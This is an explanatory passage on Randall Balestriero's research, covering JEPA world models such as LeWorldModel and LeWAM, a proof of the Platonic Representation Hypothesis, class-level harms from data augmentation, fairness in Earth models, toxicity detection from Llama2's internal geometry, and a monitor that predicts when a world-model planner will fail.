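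Recorded behaviour is usually not Gaussian. When they drew the angles of the two-jointed arm from a Gaussian, a linear function of the true angles explained 95% of the variation in the embeddings. With recordings of an agent trying to reach targets, it never explained more than 50%. They advise collecting data through something closer to random wandering. The proof uses only the variances and correlations of the embeddings, so the result is not entirely specific to SIGReg. VICReg, which controls only those properties, did as well as SIGReg on Gaussian worlds with up to 2,048 variables, but SIGReg did better when the variables had heavy tails.

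If the embedding has fewer dimensions than the world has variables, the network keeps only some of the variables, and Klindt and colleagues do not establish which ones. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) propose that JEPAs in general keep the set of features that, taken together, best predicts its own future. For example, a JEPA could keep a traffic light that changes at random because the light helps predict whether a cyclist will stop. Earlier accounts implied that it would drop the light because the light itself is unpredictable. In tests on simple image sequences, unpredictable features became easier to read from the embeddings when they helped to predict others. The theory also accounts for an awkward earlier finding that a JEPA trained on the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball.

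### LeWAM

LeWorldModel's planner starts from random actions, so it is slow and often fails when a task is long or involves contact between objects. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains one model of about 17 million parameters both to predict the next embedding and to propose actions like those in its training data. LeWAM's planner starts from these proposals and adjusts them to bring the predicted result closer to the goal.

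Over ten simulated tasks, LeWAM succeeded 93.5% of the time on average and LeWorldModel 50.9%. On Transport, a manipulation task with a lot of contact, the rates were 83.3% and 2.8%. Most of the goals were only 25 steps away. With goals 100 steps away on four of the tasks, LeWAM averaged 46.2% and LeWorldModel 10.9%. The LeWAM paper used the 100-step goal for Two-Room and described it as LeWorldModel's own setting, which conflicts with Singh's finding that only the 25-frame goal reproduces the published result.

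Much of the improvement probably comes from the proposals. When Fu and colleagues removed them and planned with the predictor alone, LeWAM did better than LeWorldModel on the cube but was only competitive with it on the T-shaped block. They also found that learning to predict actions can prevent collapse by itself, because the network can't change the recorded actions to make them easier to predict. Even so, removing SIGReg lowered planning success on the T-shaped block by 25 percentage points.

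On physical robots, LeWAM succeeded in 30 of 90 trials. Diffusion Policy, an established method for imitating demonstrations, succeeded in 35, and π0.5, which needs 13 times as much computation, succeeded in 26. In these trials LeWAM carried out its proposed actions without planning, so the results don't show whether its world model helps a real robot.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues observed that the embeddings of image models and language models become more alike as the models get larger. They suggested that all such models are converging on one representation of reality and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved a version of it in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*.

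In a hypothetical world with a finite number of states, each state has its own photograph and caption. One JEPA trains on pairs of photographs and another on pairs of captions, with both sets of pairs linking the same states. Replacing every photograph and caption with the state it describes makes the two training problems identical. If that problem has only one solution, apart from rotations, the two networks' outputs must match up to a rotation.

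The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect training and captions that completely identify their scenes, which real captions don't. The paper relaxes some of these assumptions by letting a scene have many captions and by bounding the disagreement when the pairs differ. The theorem also assumes that the loss has a single solution. Balestriero and LeCun use the spectral view from 2022 to prove this for losses that fix only the means, variances and correlations of the embeddings. They assume it for the LeJEPA loss used in their experiments, whose penalty covers the whole distribution. The theorem does not cover JEPAs with a learned predictor, such as LeWorldModel.

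The practical advice is to choose better training pairs. Two captions of the same image have only the scene in common, but two fragments of one caption also share its wording. A network trained on fragments uses up dimensions representing that wording. By the same reasoning, next-token prediction, the usual training task for language models, is inefficient because the start of a document shares its style with the rest.

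To test this, they trained a text network with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images and compared its embeddings with DINOv2's image embeddings. The score is the fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both. The network scored 0.184, compared with 0.111 for next-token prediction on the same texts and 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times larger. The ranking supports their advice, but fewer than two neighbours in ten match, which is far from the agreement in the theorem. The 0.184 is an average that leaves out a training run with a stronger penalty, which scored 0.121. Including that run lowers the average to 0.168, still ahead of Qwen. An AI captioner that could see the images wrote most of the texts, so the text network received some visual information indirectly.

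SIGReg didn't always prevent collapse in these experiments. On a smaller set of captions, 3 of 36 runs with the default penalty weight collapsed, as did runs with every other weight tested. Limiting the size of the gradients prevented most of these collapses, but not at λ = 0.05, the value that LeJEPA recommends for images.

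## What has he said and done about the safety and fairness of AI?

Balestriero has commented only briefly in public on the safety and fairness of AI. He has done more in his research, particularly on the problem that a model with a good average score can still do badly for some people or in some cases. He raised this problem in a 2024 interview.

### Public statements

On his website, Balestriero writes that bringing AI into every home puts "intense pressure" on regulators to safeguard users. He wants his theory to guide practitioners and protect users, and he expects "self-contained, provably safe, and energy efficient designs" to lead from today's human-guided systems to artificial general intelligence. The page is undated, but its account of his career ends with his move to Citadel in 2023. It doesn't define "provably safe", so it isn't clear what he would want to prove. For instance,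 a proof that small changes to a photograph never alter a network's answer wouldn't show that the answer is right.

He was more specific in August 2024, when he joined Brown and told Brown CS News that companies embellish their talk of AGI because their market value depends on it. In his view, AI systems at the time were closer to "a very effective information retriever" than to something that reflects on a question. That description has held up poorly, because AI systems have since proved long-open mathematical conjectures, for which there was no existing proof to retrieve.

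In the same interview he said that a method's need for huge amounts of compute "on its own is a bias" and harms society in the long term. He seems to have meant a bias in who can take part, because he added that he wants people to be able to build on his work with only a laptop. LeWorldModel comes fairly close to that, since it needs only one GPU, but the text network he trained on web captions does not.

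He also complained that researchers judge models by aggregate statistics without checking how they perform for, say, non-native speakers. He compared the problem to opinion polling, where a pollster has to reach people with different jobs, backgrounds and levels of education. He wants AI predictions to take similar account of the data behind them, but said the mathematical tools for this don't exist yet. He expected AI's first real-world effect to be a "much more dynamic work force" and advised everyone to stay informed about how it could affect their workplace.

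In February 2025 he spent over an hour on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The contents list in Metacast's *Want to Understand Neural Networks?* (2025) includes adversarial robustness and 22 minutes on the safety and geometry of language models. The show notes also cite the EU AI Act and its "compute restrictions", but they don't indicate who brought up the law or what Balestriero thinks of it.

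On his website and in the Brown profile, he takes no position on catastrophic risk, a pause in AI development or any particular law. He told Brown CS News that the website is for "conveying my research, not my personal views", because new researchers might abandon a promising direction on the word of somebody influential.

### Classes that lose when the average improves

His work on misleading averages began at Meta. For the 2022 paper *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet's thousand classes. They varied how severely they cropped the training photographs, from using whole photographs to allowing crops as small as 8% of the picture, and averaged the results over 20 training runs.

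Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on the class "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

Their explanation is that a crop keeps the photograph's label even when it no longer contains the labelled object. A zebra is still recognizable from a small piece, but a small crop of a graduation photograph may show only a face. A network that fits its training examples perfectly also learns these wrong labels. Any one crop size will therefore suit some classes better than others.

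Weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, also had uneven effects. It doesn't alter the images, so cropping can't fully explain the unevenness.

The losses also carried over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues trained a linear probe on the network's embeddings of wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, which has 10,000 classes. Accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% when the original training used random crops. Someone who chooses a network for its high average accuracy could therefore get one that does poorly on the species they care about.

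The number of classes that lose out is less clear. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, cropping failed to help 4.5% of ImageNet classes, but with a thousand classes tested, some of these could be flukes. At 99% confidence, the figure was 2.6%, or 26 classes, whereas chance alone should produce about ten at most. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer network, the figure was only 0.1% even at 95% confidence.

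The barn spider example has not held up well either. In a 2024 follow-up, *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim, Balestriero and colleagues repeated the analysis with corrected labels that allow more than one right answer per photograph. Accuracy on barn spiders again fell with the original labels, this time from 63% to 47%, but with the corrected labels it was highest under the strongest cropping. For the 50 classes that had lost the most accuracy, the average drop shrank from 5% to 1%. The number of classes losing more than four percentage points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11 points.

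Some of the harm was real. In 2022, Balestriero and his coauthors had tried cropping only the classes that benefited, but the other classes still got worse. In the follow-up, Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a tight crop of a car can look like a photograph from the class "wheel", so the network learns to call wheels cars. To prevent this, the crops of cars need changing. Adjusting the augmentation in this way raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

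### Rare words

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and some tokens are far more common than others. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) asked whether weight decay makes a model worse at predicting the rare ones. They trained four models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews.

They measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct token a higher probability, and averaged it in two ways. The usual average counts every occurrence of a token, so common tokens dominate. The balanced average gives each distinct token the same weight, so a rare surname counts as much as "the". When they raised the weight decay setting from 0 to 1, the balanced average rose from 0.066 to 0.163 but the usual one rose from 0.051 to 0.068, so an engineer who watched only the usual average would miss most of the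 damage.

At realistic settings, however, weight decay did little damage. With weight decay at 0.1, a common choice for large language models, the balanced loss was 0.070. Even at 1, per-token accuracy fell only from 98.80% to 98.71%. These figures are also for the reviews used in training, and accuracy near 99% at predicting the next token suggests that the models had largely memorized them. The figures don't measure how well the models would predict rare words in new text.

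Pinto and colleagues argue that common tokens often reflect the language of majority groups, which would connect the result to Balestriero's worry about non-native speakers. But they trained on raw text with no information about the writers, so the experiment can't show who would be harmed.

### Islands and coastlines

In *No Location Left Behind*, Cai and Balestriero (2025) checked whether models of the Earth are less accurate in some places than in others. The models they tested take a longitude and latitude and return a value for that point, such as whether it is land or sea. Researchers hope to use such models for climate and emissions data.

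Cai and Balestriero built a dataset, FAIR-Earth, to compare places. It puts land and sea, rainfall, temperature, carbon dioxide and population density on one grid, with points a tenth of a degree apart (about 11 km at the equator). It also labels islands and coastlines so that researchers can score them separately.

With 25,000 training points, a leading method for telling land from sea had these average losses:

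| Place | Loss |
|---|---|
| Sea | 0.08 |
| Land | 0.12 |
| Coastline | 0.82 |
| Island | 2.61 |

On coastlines and islands, the leading method did worse than a model that gave "land" and "sea" equal odds everywhere, which would have a loss of 0.69. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 30,000 points reduced the loss on islands only slightly, from 2.74 to 2.51.

That method builds its map out of spherical harmonics, which are smooth waves that each cover the whole globe. A map made from only a few waves is too coarse to show a small island. Adding more waves allows finer detail, but the waves that fit one island also cause ripples elsewhere. Versions of the model that did better on land tended to do worse on islands, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.88.

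Cai and Balestriero replaced the waves with wavelets, which Balestriero had used for animal sounds early in his career. Since a wavelet is concentrated in one place, the model can add detail around an island without affecting a distant continent. The correlation became positive but was only 0.04 at 15,000 training points.

Cai and Balestriero accept that islands will always be harder than open ocean, because so much of an island is close to a boundary. They consider a model fair if its performance on different groups improves together, even if its accuracy is not equal across them.

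### Detecting toxic text

The spline theory led to a more direct safety tool. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) used it to detect abusive text from a language model's internal workings. They applied the theory to the feedforward network in each layer, since it doesn't cover attention.

For each layer, they computed seven numbers. Four measure the share of units switched on as the model reads the text, and three measure how close the text's tokens lie to the borders of their regions. Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so each text has 224 numbers. They trained a simple linear classifier on these numbers to separate toxic texts from harmless ones.

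The detector scored 99.18%, which is the chance that it would rank a random toxic text above a random harmless one. The best of six existing detectors scored 82.08%. A version that used only the first three layers scored about 95% and took five milliseconds per text, about as fast as the quickest of the six.

The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The researchers trained the new classifier on examples from the same collection as the test, while the other six detectors were ready-made. They also made many of the toxic texts by inserting a toxic sentence at a random point in an unrelated passage. A classifier could do well on these by detecting the sudden change of subject. Inserting harmless sentences into other passages would have shown whether this one did.

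A test on Wikipedia comments is more convincing because they contain no such insertions. The method scored 99.88% on that test, compared with 98.85% for the best entry in a public competition. It also flagged as toxic some comments that human raters had wrongly marked as clean. But its average score was about 86% with only 10% of the training labels. The paper also reports that the safety training of language models at the time had weaknesses that a user could exploit.

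### Warning signs in a world model

In *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids* (September 2026), Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk used the geometry to predict when a planner would fail. Their method depends heavily on Balestriero's earlier work. They monitor LeWorldModel, and their main measurement is the centroid from the 2019 account of regions as a power diagram. They compute it by adding up the rows of the table of slopes for part of the network. The centroid shows which changes in the input that part responds to.

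Walker and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's encoder sometimes represents the goal correctly while its predictor fails to respond to it. They can detect this failure from the centroids before the system acts. When the predictor's score is below a threshold, their "gate" gives the planner a closer goal.

They tested it with goals 75 steps away, much further than the 25 steps at which the model usually succeeds. The gate flagged 29% of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block and 50% of attempts in Two-Room, and moved those goals to 50 steps away. For comparison, they also moved the same number of goals at random:

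| Task | Original goals | Closer goals at random | Closer goals chosen by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped block | 18.8% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Two-Room | 34.8% | 38.4% | 48.0% |

The gate flagged attempts accurately. None of the flagged attempts on the block task had reached the original goal, and only 3.8% of those in Two-Room had. With goals at the usual distance, the false alarm rate was zero on the block task and 1% in Two-Room. But the last two columns count reaching the closer goal as a success, so part of the improvement comes from setting an easier task. The random comparison suggests that the gate's choices added about four percentage points on the block task and ten in Two-Room.

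It is also unclear how much the centroids add to simpler measurements. With distant goals, the best centroid score for telling failures from successes was 0.960 out of a perfect 1 on the block task and 0.978 in Two-Room. A standard score based on the distance between embeddings reached 0.947 and 0.945. With goals at the usual distance in Two-Room, the standard score was the best of all, at 0.971. Walker and colleagues tested only LeWorldModel, on two simulated tasks. They chose the gate's thresholds from measurements, so the gate doesn't carry the guarantee that "provably safe" implies.
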